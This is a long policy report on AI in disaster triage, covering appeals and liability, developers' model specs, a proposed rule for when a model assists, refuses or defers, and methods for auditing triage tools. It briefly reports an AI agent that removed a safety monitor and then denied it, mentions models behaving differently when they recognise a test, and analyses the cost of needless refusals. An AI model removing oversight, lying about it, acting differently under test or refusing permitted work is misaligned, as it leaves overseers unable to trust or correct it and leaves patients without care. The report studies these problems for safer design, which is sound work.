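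Explaining a refusal of care does not reverse it. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, proposes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who do not get a proper explanation should be able to file a complaint. A complaint might improve a hospital's conduct in the next disaster, but it is far too slow to help the patient who was refused. The table compares the main routes.

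| Route | Likely time | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculating a score, as in Pittsburgh | Minutes, if staff are free | A ventilator |
| Committee appeal against withdrawal, as in Pittsburgh | As long as it takes to gather three people | Continued treatment |
| Request under EU data protection law | Up to a month, or longer if complex | An explanation |
| Complaint to the US civil rights office | Weeks to years | A change of policy |
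| Lawsuit for damages | Often years | Money |

Only the first two are likely to help a patient who needs a ventilator today. Courts can issue emergency orders, but a Pittsburgh team aims to finish its first assessment within 90 minutes, and few families could find a lawyer and medical evidence in that time. Complaints work better before a disaster, as disability organisations showed in 2020 when states rewrote their triage plans.

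Even without legal immunity, compensation is hard to win because the family usually has to show that the patient would probably have survived with treatment. Suppose a program wrongly refuses care to three patients whose chances of survival with treatment were 80%, 50% and 20%. Only the first family could show that survival was more likely than not. Some American states instead allow a claim for the lost chance. If a court valued a life at $1 million, the third family could receive $200,000. Under the stricter rule, a program could make mistakes about patients with poor odds for years without anyone having to pay compensation.

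European families will soon have one more option. The EU withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in 2025, but its new product liability rules explicitly include software and apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a death caused by its defective software even if the manufacturer was not careless, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. These rules would help if a program misread a patient's blood test, but would do little if it correctly ranked the patient last under the hospital's own policy, because the software would have worked as intended.

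An appeal can also harm the next patient. If a hospital keeps a ventilator unused while it checks a disputed score, the patient who would otherwise get it may die. If it gives that patient the ventilator immediately, the ventilator may be in use when the other family wins its appeal, and under the Pittsburgh rules staff would not take it from someone who was improving. The hospital could promise the next free ventilator to the patient whose appeal succeeded, but that helps only if one becomes free in time.

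## When a model should assist, refuse or defer

Appeals and lawsuits begin after a hospital has refused someone care. Companies that develop language models can act earlier, by writing rules for how a model should respond to questions about rationing. The model can assist, refuse, or defer to an authorised person or an adopted protocol. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish general guidance on how their models should respond. Neither seems to have published a rule for choosing which of two patients gets a ventilator, so hospitals have to infer an answer from that guidance.

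### What the developers' rules cover

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current edition on October 29, 2026. That edition is built on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant professional norms. Those norms conflict in triage. For example, the Pittsburgh framework uses age to break ties, while German medical societies forbid ranking patients by age.

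OpenAI also ranks instructions by their source. An earlier edition of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) put OpenAI's own fixed "root" rules first, followed by system messages, developers' instructions, users' requests and easily changed guidelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this order essentially unchanged in the new edition. The order reflects who built the software rather than who has authority over patients, so a programmer who writes a product's setup instructions outranks a triage officer who types into it. A hospital protocol that the model opens as a file has no authority until a developer or user tells the model to follow it.

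According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI used the February 2025 edition to tell models to give medical information without giving regulated advice. OpenAI clearly expects medical use, since in November 2026 it began offering developers healthcare versions of its models that search medical evidence and cite what they find (Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026)).

OpenAI's red lines rule out using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 edition kept those red lines. A list that puts foreigners last seems to fit that phrase. It is less clear whether a SOFA cut-off that wrongly turns away Black patients fits it too.

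OpenAI asks models to take extra care with actions that are hard to undo. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the new edition of the Model Spec. An agent (a model that can act without approval for each step) pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic relies more on character and judgement than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave, but Anthropic wrote it for general-access models and says it does not fully fit some specialised ones. A hospital that buys a specialised model should therefore ask which rules apply. When life is at risk, as in a disaster, Claude should always refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information, according to *Anthropic revises Claude's 'Constitution,' and hints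 at chatbot consciousness*.

Usage policies govern customers rather than models. OpenAI's October 2025 policy barred customers from automating high-stakes medical decisions without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy required a qualified professional to review healthcare outputs, but only in consumer products, which might exclude a tool that only hospital staff see. Neither requirement seems to specify how thorough the review must be, although clinicians often accept a machine's mistakes. Anthropic's latest update, effective November 12, 2026, tightened the rules on AI-controlled hardware (Goa, 2026, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*), which could affect rescue drones.

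Publishing a rule does not ensure that models follow it. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the new edition, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### A rule with four inputs

A hospital could fill much of the gap with a rule that depends on four facts about each request:

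- **Authority:** who is asking, and whether the hospital or government has given them a say in this decision.
- **Protocol:** whether the hospital or government has adopted a triage protocol that covers the case.
- **Output:** whether the person wants information (such as a score or a draft), a ranking of actual patients, or an action.
- **Time:** whether a qualified person can make or confirm the decision before the delay harms a patient.

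| Output | Authorised requester and adopted protocol | Either one missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Assist | Assist, but share patient records only with people entitled to see them |
| Ranking | Assist by applying the protocol and showing each step | Defer: give the facts without choosing a patient |
| Action | Assist within limits set beforehand, and ask before doing anything irreversible | Defer to the nearest qualified person |

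Urgency can change these answers. Suppose a bus crashes on a flooded road, and the uninjured driver can reach a chatbot but no emergency service. The driver has no authority and no protocol, but nobody better placed is available. The model should take the driver through the START questions for each passenger, because START is a published method designed for such scenes. Likewise, an agent that cannot get confirmation in time should take only the steps its protocol already specifies for that situation.

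A model should refuse requests that no authority or protocol could make acceptable, such as ranking people by race. It should defer on most other difficult requests, but it can still help in many ways when it does.

### Five requests

The table shows what each of the four positions on AI's role in triage would have a model do in five cases.

| Request | Rank the patients | Inform clinicians | Give equal chances | Copy a trusted person |
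|---|---|---|---|---|
| A triage officer wants SOFA scores checked | Check them, then rank | Check them | Check them if the lottery uses them | Check them, then apply that person's priorities |
| A hospital wants a protocol drafted | Draft a formula with cut-offs | Draft rules for a human team | Draft a lottery | Write down a senior doctor's priorities |
| A doctor with no protocol asks which of two patients to ventilate | Name the one with the better expected result | Estimate both patients' chances | Suggest drawing lots | Choose as the trusted person would |
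| An official wants patients ranked by citizenship | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, if the hospital forbids copying favouritism |
| A dispatch agent loses contact with its supervisors | Send help where it should save most lives | Let the crews choose | Draw lots among similar calls | Choose as the commander would |

#### Checking SOFA scores

All four positions allow the model to check the officer's scores, although an equal lottery does not use them. The model should ask whether the protocol uses SOFA or SOFA-2 and list any organ that staff have not tested, rather than score it as healthy without saying so. This fits "Be clear about capabilities and limits", a section that OpenAI added to the Spec in August 2026 (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026)).

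Checking a score can also change a ranking. Suppose the protocol excludes patients who score above 11, and the officer's total for a patient is 12. The officer gave 3 points for the lungs, but the patient was not on breathing support and should have received 2, so the model calculates a total of 11. The model should point out that this correction makes the patient eligible, and someone should confirm the correction at the bedside.

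#### Drafting a protocol

The positions also allow a model to help draft a protocol, but they differ on what the protocol should contain. The model should ask the hospital what to maximise, how to break ties and when staff may withdraw a ventilator. Where the hospital has not decided, the model should offer alternatives and estimate how many patients would survive under each. If it makes these choices silently, a committee could approve the model's moral preferences without noticing them.

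People usually have time to review draft rules before a disaster. The model can help them find gaps by testing the rules on invented patients. New York's published rules, for example, left out a SOFA score of 7.

#### Choosing between two patients without a protocol

The positions differ most on the case of the doctor who has one ventilator, two patients and no protocol. Under all of them, the doctor would still start by looking for another ventilator, checking whether either patient could manage with a mask or has refused ventilation, and calling a colleague if there is time.

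If the doctor must still choose, she is the qualified person, so deferring means helping her decide. Suppose the patients' chances of survival are about 80% and 20%. The model could reply that she should choose the first patient if she wants to save the most lives, and that a coin toss would give both an equal chance but save about 30 fewer lives over 100 such choices. If the estimates were 55% and 50%, it should say that the difference is too small to rely on.

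Supporters of ranking could object that this leaves an exhausted doctor with a moral question when she asked for an answer. But the model can keep its reply short, and if she says she has no time to choose an aim, it can apply a published protocol, such as her state's, and tell her which one it used. She then gets an answer that doesn't depend on the model's own preferences.

OpenAI's new guidance supports a conditional answer. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, the company says a model may point out consequences a person has overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This is a problem for DARPA's systems, which copy a trusted person's priorities by predicting what that person would choose and acting on the prediction. A commander who has tested such a system and delegated to it in advance has at least decided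 to rely on it, unlike a doctor who has just typed a question.

#### Ranking by citizenship

Citizenship does not affect whether a ventilator will save someone, so it has no place in a ranking by survival, a clinician's assessment or an equal lottery. But a system that copies human decisions will reproduce any favouritism in them unless the hospital limits what it may copy.

The model should refuse to rank patients by citizenship whatever the official's rank, even if an adopted protocol calls for it. Otherwise a discriminatory government could get such a ranking by passing a rule. If the official has authority over triage, the model can still offer to rank the patients without using citizenship. It can also help with a legitimate related task, such as counting how many patients need an interpreter. But if the official then asks for a ranking by home language, the model should refuse, because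 that could be an indirect way to rank by citizenship. Mowshowitz reports that the new Spec tells models not to get around a prohibition by indirect means, and models shouldn't help users do so either.

There is a serious objection to letting a private company decide which public rules its model will apply. That is a reason to keep the list of forbidden criteria short and limit it to traits unrelated to need or benefit. Age should not be on the list because it helps predict survival and governments disagree about whether to use it. The model should follow the local lawful protocol on age.

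#### Dispatching without supervisors

Suppose a flood cuts a dispatch agent off from its supervisors while it has three rescue boats and twelve waiting calls. Under all four positions, it should keep trying to restore contact, record what it does and hand back control as soon as a supervisor answers. The positions differ on which call should get the next boat.

Under the four-input rule, the agent keeps using the method its supervisors approved, within the limits they set. The 2025 Spec required every grant of autonomy to include a point at which the model must stop until someone renews its permission. In a flood, simply stopping could leave twelve callers without help, so when its permission runs out, the agent should send the list of calls to the boat crews and let them choose. The crews are also qualified, and the agent may be able to reach them by radio even when headquarters doesn't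 respond. Until its permission runs out, the agent should still ask the crews about any step that is hard to reverse, such as leaving a casualty behind.

The agent should not assume that the outage is a drill. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec has a root-level rule that models must treat their actions' side effects as real, even when a task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. But the same edition moved the broader rule about controlling side effects from root to user level, so users can now override it. A rescue service should check whether its supplier's settings override that broader rule.

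### The cost of refusing

Patients in triage get worse while a model does nothing, so a refusal can harm them. Refusing can still seem safe to a developer, because nobody can blame the model for picking the wrong patient. OpenAI told models in the 2025 edition of its Model Spec to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. That default makes more sense for a request to build a weapon than for triage, because refusing to help build a weapon leaves nobody worse off.

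The harm a refusal does depends on what the person asked for. Suppose a nurse asks how to set up an unfamiliar ventilator, and nobody else on the ward knows. If the model refuses, the patient may die and nobody benefits. If a doctor instead asks which of two patients should get a ventilator and the model refuses, one of them will still get it, unless the refusal causes a fatal delay.

In the doctor's case, refusing could do harm because she may choose worse without help. If she would otherwise do no better than chance, and the model could only match SOFA combined with age, refusing would lead to about three more deaths per 100 choices, going by the St Louis data. The number would be higher with a better model and lower with a skilled doctor. The conditional answer should avoid most of these deaths because it gives her the same estimates.

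### One preference in thousands of hospitals

A model's preference can also do harm because it is the same everywhere. Suppose 2,000 hospitals each have one patient with a psychiatric history who should get the last bed. If each hospital's doctor independently has a 10% chance of wrongly passing over that patient, about 200 patients will wrongly be denied the bed, and the number will usually fall between 175 and 225. Now suppose all the hospitals follow one model, and there is a 10% chance that it always makes this mistake and a 90% chance that it never does. The expected number is still 200, but the actual number will be either zero or 2,000.

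When hospitals all use the same model, a patient who transfers faces the same mistake at the next hospital. The mistake is also harder to detect, because no hospital chooses differently. Anthropic writes in its constitution that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so their mistakes compound. But once someone finds the mistake, the developer can correct it in every copy, whereas 2,000 doctors would each have to change.

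Uniformity across hospitals can be good. Supporters of ranking could say that a patient's survival should not depend on which hospital the ambulance reaches, and a public protocol can provide that consistency. The danger is that a model's own preference could shape decisions at many hospitals without anyone having adopted it. Having the model apply each hospital's own protocol reduces this risk, because decisions can then differ where the protocols do. Some of the risk returns if thousands of hospitals ask the same model to draft those protocols, which is another reason for it to offer alternatives.

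A model trained to avoid medical questions would also refuse to help a nurse with an unfamiliar ventilator, and it would do so in every hospital that used it.

These harms support treating requests for information differently from requests to rank patients. Refusing to give information can lead to deaths and benefits no one. Every hospital should have the same facts, though an error in the model's facts would spread across hospitals. Declining to choose a patient does less harm if the model still gives the estimates, and it prevents one undeclared preference in the model from deciding thousands of cases.

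### Writing the rule so that it can be tested

A developer has to turn written rules into training before those rules can affect a model's behaviour. *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automated much of this work. The researchers labelled rules from OpenAI's Spec by features such as topic and whether the rule required or forbade something. They then grouped the rules into ten small specifications of 8 to 13 rules each.

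For up to five rounds per specification, one language model wrote requests designed to provoke a violation and another answered them. When a judge model found a violation, the system produced a compliant answer to the same request. The researchers then trained three small models to prefer the compliant answers.

The table shows average compliance scores across the ten specifications, where higher is better.

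| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The gains were uneven, with GPT-oss improving by 0.23 on one specification and only 0.02 on another. A language model did the scoring, so the results depend on how accurately it applied the rules. Wang and colleagues report that the training did not make the models overcautious, but the study used general rules, so a triage rule would need its own test.

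Their method for resolving conflicts could cause trouble in a hospital. Among rules that apply at the same stage of a conversation, prohibitions take priority over instructions to help. One of their examples of a conflict is a rule that encourages detailed answers and another that forbids medical advice. Under this ordering, the model would withhold the advice, even from a triage officer. A hospital could avoid this by writing the duty to help as a prohibition too:

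- Do not refuse to calculate a score for a member of the triage team.
- Do not name a patient to treat first unless an authorised person asks and an adopted protocol covers the case.
- If you do not name a patient, do not end the reply without each patient's estimated chance of survival, any missing facts and the number of the on-call triage officer.

The full rule would add an exception for emergencies when nobody qualified is available. An assessor can mark each line as followed or broken, and an unnecessary refusal counts as a failure. Flat prohibitions may also be easier for models to follow, as they were for the small models that Singh and colleagues tested.

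The four inputs give 24 test cases, since authority, protocol and time each have two possible answers and there are three kinds of output. The hospital should write down the correct response to each case before it runs the model, then change one input at a time. If a doctor asks for a ranking, adding a hospital protocol should change the response from deferring to assisting. Changing only a patient's citizenship should not affect the response.

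Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. For triage, a hard case such as the doctor without a protocol would teach a model more than an easy one such as the ranking by citizenship. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found that developers have had little independent guidance on writing specifications. Their paper, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, offers advice and lists eight open problems.

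Vague terms also need definitions that two assessors would apply the same way. For example, "a qualified person can be reached in time" could mean that the on-call triage officer answers within five minutes and that each of the two patients has a staff member free to squeeze a breathing bag until then.

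## How to audit an AI system used in triage

A hospital can check a language model's replies against a written rule, but it also needs to know how many patients would survive if staff followed the tool, and whether staff would notice its mistakes. It has to test the tool before anyone relies on it and keep testing it for as long as staff use it. Scoring rules and learned models need most of the same checks as language models.

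### Replaying past patients under scarcity

Withholding ventilators to test a triage tool would be unethical, but a hospital can replay a past surge on a computer as if it had fewer of them. *Simulating crisis triage* explains how, using the records of 2,365 adults who were on ventilators in one New York City hospital system in spring 2020. All of them really received a ventilator, so the researchers know who survived with one. The replay has five steps:

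1. Set the supply. The system had 263 ventilators before the pandemic, and the simulated crisis begins when patients need more than 250.
2. At 10 a.m. each day, the program uses the protocol under test to rank new patients and those due for reassessment.
3. It hands out ventilators in that order. Patients who miss out, or lose a ventilator, die in the simulation.
4. At 11 p.m., patients who really died or came off a ventilator that day leave, which frees their ventilators for the next morning.
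5. The crisis ends after two days in a row with ventilators to spare.

The researchers ran the replay 10,000 times for each of eight strategies, including a lottery, a queue and protocols from New York, Pittsburgh and California. The paper describes only the method, and the survival results will appear separately. To audit an AI tool, a hospital could have it rank the patients in step 2, giving it only what staff had recorded by 10 a.m.

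In an earlier replay by the same group, *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applied New York's rules to 674 patients over a simulated 15-day crisis. On average, about 164 patients lost a ventilator or never got one. In reality, 44.4% of them had survived, compared with 34.8% of the patients who received a ventilator taken from someone else. Rules meant to save the most lives therefore seem to have moved ventilators to patients who were less likely to survive, although a gap of this size could still be due to chance.

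More than nine in ten of the patients who went without a ventilator had been using one and lost it. Herington and colleagues left reassessment out of their Rochester simulation to keep it simple, so they could not have found this problem.

Walsh and colleagues then split New York's lowest-priority group by current SOFA score. In a new replay, only 25.3% of the patients denied a ventilator had survived in reality. But the researchers tested this change on the same patients whose records had suggested it, which tends to make a change look better than it is. Testing on later patients is fairer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Health Care Resources* (2023) describes an AI policy for allocating ventilators that was trained on admissions up to July 2021, with a final test on 5,271 admissions from October 2021 onwards.

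An auditor should also vary the assumed chance that a patient dies after being refused a ventilator, because some patients would survive without one. *Simulating crisis triage* includes runs in which refusal kills 90% or 70% of the patients who actually survived. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) also treats the chance of death after refusal as adjustable. Suppose a tool would have refused 100 patients, 40 of whom actually survived. It causes 40 extra deaths if refusal is always fatal, and 28 if refusal is fatal 70% of the time. Using the same percentage for every patient reduces these deaths by the same proportion for every tool, so it should seldom change which tool does best. Letting the percentage depend on how sick each patient was would be a harder test.

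Missing data can also distort a replay. Both New York studies scored any unrecorded organ as healthy. In the 2023 replay, 31% of the patients the rules first put in the top group lacked at least three of the six organ scores. Only 20% of those patients survived, compared with 40% of the whole group.

The 2026 method has two further gaps. The researchers could not reproduce the risk estimates in Pittsburgh's 2021 policy, so they used SOFA points instead, and their results will not apply directly to the 2021 policy. Their averages also leave out the 5% of runs with the longest crises, which a hospital preparing for a disaster should look at separately.

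### Running the tool silently beside clinicians

In a silent trial, the tool runs on current patients, but the clinicians treating them do not see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 on images set aside during development to 0.50 in the silent trial, the same as guessing.

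The main cause was a change in file format from JPEG to PNG. Converting the new images raised the AUC to 0.85, and after retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. Replaying the old records would not have exposed the fault, because those images were JPEGs.

Because everyone who needs a ventilator gets one on ordinary days, a silent trial also lets the hospital compare every prediction with what happened under treatment. But a trial run on ordinary days cannot show how the triage tool performs when staff are exhausted and blood tests are missing.

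Staff can record their own predictions alongside the system's. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes the Mount Sinai comparison, in which nurses had to enter a prediction at the end of triage. Even so, 13% of visits had no recorded prediction. If nurses skipped the question mostly when they were busy, the comparison left out the conditions closest to a disaster.

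*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported AUC or similar measures, and far fewer checked the tool's output against the facts about patients in the clinic. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review's co-author Melissa McCradden says silent trials should be mandatory. The case for requiring them is especially strong for triage tools, because a wrong ranking can kill someone within hours and a silent trial puts almost nobody at risk.

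### Logging each decision

Once staff rely on the tool, the hospital needs a record of every recommendation. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard nine-field record called MedLog. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Example from a triage team |
|---|---|
| Header | Record 1187, 03:42 |
| Model | Survival model, version 2.3 |
| User | Triage officer on duty |
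| Target | Patient B |
| Inputs | Age, pulse, oxygen; creatinine missing |
| Internal artifacts | Range of uncertainty, 35% to 65% |
| Outputs | 50% chance of survival, second of three |
| Outcomes | Ventilator at 04:10; left hospital alive |
| Feedback | "Patient A has refused a ventilator" |

MedLog has no separate field for the clinician's reason, so a hospital would have to require clinicians to enter it under feedback. The system opens each record before the model answers, so a record exists even if there is a crash, and it can add the outcome weeks later.

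Logs can reveal faults that earlier tests missed. In Bern, Noori and colleagues logged a model that warns intensive care staff of failing circulation or breathing. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last blood lactate test was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to associate the lack of a recent test with lower risk. Its developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found little, because their test left out the times when measurements were missing.

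### Reviewing deaths, overrides and errors

After a disaster, reviewers can start with patients who died after being refused a ventilator or taken off one. For each patient, they can correct any wrong inputs, rerun the version of the tool named in the log, and see whether the patient would have received or kept a ventilator. They should also review a sample of the recommendations that staff accepted, because automation bias leads people to accept wrong ones.

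A clinician may override an alert without either the clinician or the system being wrong. In Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues logged alerts about 15 patients with tetanus, and clinicians more often ignored alerts about the sickest. They may have been tired of alerts or already known how sick those patients were. A reviewer cannot tell which unless the reason is recorded.

Reviewers should then compare errors by group. For failing circulation, the Bern model's AUC was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. For failing breathing, it was 0.97 for patients under 50 and 0.82 for those aged 65 or older. Only 64 of the 212 patients were women, so the difference between the sexes is uncertain. Reviewers also need to check calibration in each group.

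### Paired tests that change one detail

A paired test changes one detail of a case and keeps everything else the same. This isolates the effect of that detail, which a comparison between real groups cannot do because the groups differ in many ways at once. For example, the auditor describes two patients who need the same ventilator and asks the tool to choose, then adds a detail such as a psychiatric history to one patient's record and asks again. The study of stigmatising details in emergency records used a similar method.

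Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 of these pairs. In 910, the choice stays the same. In 60, the labelled patient wins the ventilator without the label and loses it with the label. In the other 30, the label helps the patient. If the label had no systematic effect, the 90 changes would be like tosses of a fair coin, with about 45 going each way. McNemar's statistic measures how far the split is from even:

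statistic = (moves against − moves in favour)² ÷ (moves against + moves in favour)

The test statistic is (60 − 30)² ÷ 90, which is 10. Chance alone would produce a value of 10 or more in only about 2 of every 1,000 such tests.

The formula does not include the 910 unchanged pairs, so the same 60 and 30 would also give 10 in a test of 100,000 pairs, although the label would then matter far less. The auditor should therefore also report the net shift, which here is 30 in 1,000, or 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1% to 4.9%.

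Several mistakes in the design could mislead the auditor:

- A language model's answers can vary even when the record does not change. In San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged a language model that answered the same questions about the same patients several times. Its answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% when the question was about infections. The auditor should run some identical pairs to measure this variation.
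- Choosing cases after seeing the answers can create a false effect. If the auditor keeps only cases that the patient won without the label, every change will count against the patient.
- Testing 18 different labels at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm even if none of them mattered.

A statistic of 10 is strong evidence that the label affects the tool's choices, but it doesn't measure how many patients would die as a result. If both patients in every pair are equally likely to survive, the label causes no extra deaths on average, though it may still be unfair. If the labelled patients have an 80% chance of survival and the others have 50%, the 60 changes against labelled patients cause an average of 18 extra deaths, and the 30 in their favour prevent 9. The label may also be medically relevant, in which case some of the changes are improvements.

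Clinicians might also reject the system's recommendation, and a paired test doesn't cover how staff respond to its output. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) point out in *From model failure to system harm* that safety depends on whether staff notice an output, trust it, check it and act on it.

A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec has a rule about apparent tests, but it covers only side effects. A model's written reasoning may not show what drove its answer, and Hosseini and colleagues could not see the GPT models' raw reasoning in their 2026 kidney experiments.

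### What an audit cannot observe

Nobody can observe whether a patient who died without a ventilator would have lived with one. A model retrained on such deaths can therefore underestimate a patient's chance of surviving with treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and a model predicts 9% for someone with failing lungs who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses, and the patient dies. When developers retrain the model on such cases, its prediction for similar patients falls to 0%, even if ECMO has improved in the meantime.

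*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simplified case, that a model's accuracy can rise as patients come to harm. Suppose a model divides 200 patients into two equal groups. With treatment, 80% of the first group and 40% of the second survive, and the model's AUC is 0.71. The hospital then stops treating the second group, and its survival falls to 10%. Thirty more patients die, but the AUC rises to 0.85. In a real shortage, the hospital might have had to refuse some patients, but the higher AUC would not be evidence that it refused the right ones.

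Researchers have proposed several partial remedies. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. Balcarcel and colleagues discuss models that estimate each patient's outcome under a specified treatment, but these need strong assumptions when the data do not come from a randomised trial. They also describe trials that randomly assign whole hospitals to use a tool or not, then compare patients' outcomes. Such trials can take years, and researchers cannot plan them around disasters, whose timing is unpredictable.

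Comparing patients who won a tie-breaking lottery with those who lost could provide some of the missing evidence, as with UPMC's drug lottery, but it would provide no evidence about patients whose scores were too poor to enter the draw.

Rare disasters are also hard to audit for, because past data may contain nothing like them. Ordinary bad weather provides partial evidence. Noori and colleagues logged 2.9 million predictions by a model at Mount Sinai that estimates whether patients will miss appointments. Its AUC was 0.646 on normal days and fell by up to 0.084 during severe weather. Storms affect attendance directly, so the drop might be larger or smaller for a model that predicts survival. A hospital can also delete laboratory results or old records from past cases and see how the tool's rankings change, but this tests only the failures the hospital anticipates.

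### How the published proposals compare

The published proposals mostly cover different stages of an audit. *Protocol to assess performance of crisis standards of care guidelines* (2021) comes closest to triage, since it measures how accurately rationing rules predict outcomes and then simulates decisions. MedLog records a tool's activity once it is running. It isn't specific to triage but could record ventilator decisions, though auditors would still have to define what counts as a failure.

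*Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* combines checks on bias, explanations, performance and legal compliance, and sends the results to people in the hospital with authority to act on them. In *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose setting the required reliability in advance and letting the tool act alone only on cases where it meets that level. People would have to review the rest. This approach is better suited to tools that read scans than to tools that rank patients, because a patient's rank also depends on who else is waiting.

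A hospital would need parts of all four, but it should not assume they work in practice, because *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed tools, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire those tools.

### Who should audit, and what they should publish

Developers know a tool best but benefit from a favorable audit, and a hospital that has paid for the tool may also be reluctant to find fault with it. *From eminence to evidence to intelligence-based medicine* proposes that a separate algorithm compare the tool's outputs with clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes, overseen by a governance board that has no part in running the tool. The second algorithm could miss the tool's errors if both were trained on the same records, so people should choose the test cases and review the disagreements.

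The auditors should include someone from outside the hospital who can read the logs and rerun the tool. They should also consult groups the tool is likely to rank low, since disability organisations found faults in state triage plans that officials had approved.

*Beyond ideals* lists what organisations are asked to report under existing audit frameworks, including the datasets, test results, plans for reducing risk, final decisions and any changes after the audit. For triage, a hospital should also report the protocol, the outcome the tool predicts, survival by group and the results of paired tests, including the failures. Herington and colleagues published their code and anonymised patient data, which lets outsiders rerun the simulation with other assumptions. Individual decision logs should stay private. Auditors should keep some paired cases secret until they have used them, or a developer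 could train the tool to pass.

### When to suspend the tool

The hospital should decide before a disaster which audit results would lead it to suspend the tool, because a team that depends on the tool will be tempted to explain away bad results. Some faults, such as ranking patients by a forbidden trait or running an unaudited version, justify suspension after a single confirmed case.

Other limits must be numerical. For paired tests, a hospital could decide to suspend a tool if the whole confidence interval for the net shift is above 1%. The interval in the example above, 1.1% to 4.9%, would narrowly meet that condition. If the interval included 1%, the auditor would need to test more pairs.

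During a crisis, the hospital can check predictions for the patients it treats. Suppose the tool gave each of 50 such patients a 70% chance of survival, so about 35 should live. If the predictions were right, there would be only about a 1% chance that 27 or fewer would live, so the hospital could suspend the tool if that happened. The cause might be a shortage of nurses rather than a fault in the model, but the predictions would be too high either way. Reviewers who repeat the check every day need a stricter limit, because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

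In Bern, Noori and colleagues kept a running total of the difference in AUC between men and women, so that small differences in the same direction would add up. In early February 2026 the total reached 0.231, just over the warning threshold of 0.225, and then fell. The researchers thought small numbers of patients had probably caused the spike. A warning like this should prompt a review within hours, and the system should be suspended if the difference persists or reviewers find a fault that could affect the next patient.

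Suspending a tool can also do harm, depending on what replaces it. SOFA alone was barely better than a lottery in St Louis, so a flawed model might still save more lives than the paper rule. A hospital should therefore test its fallback in the same replay and compare the two before setting the limits. If the fault does not affect the scores, the hospital can suspend only the ranking and let the tool keep filling them in. Staff should practise working without the tool, since a power failure could disable it without warning.
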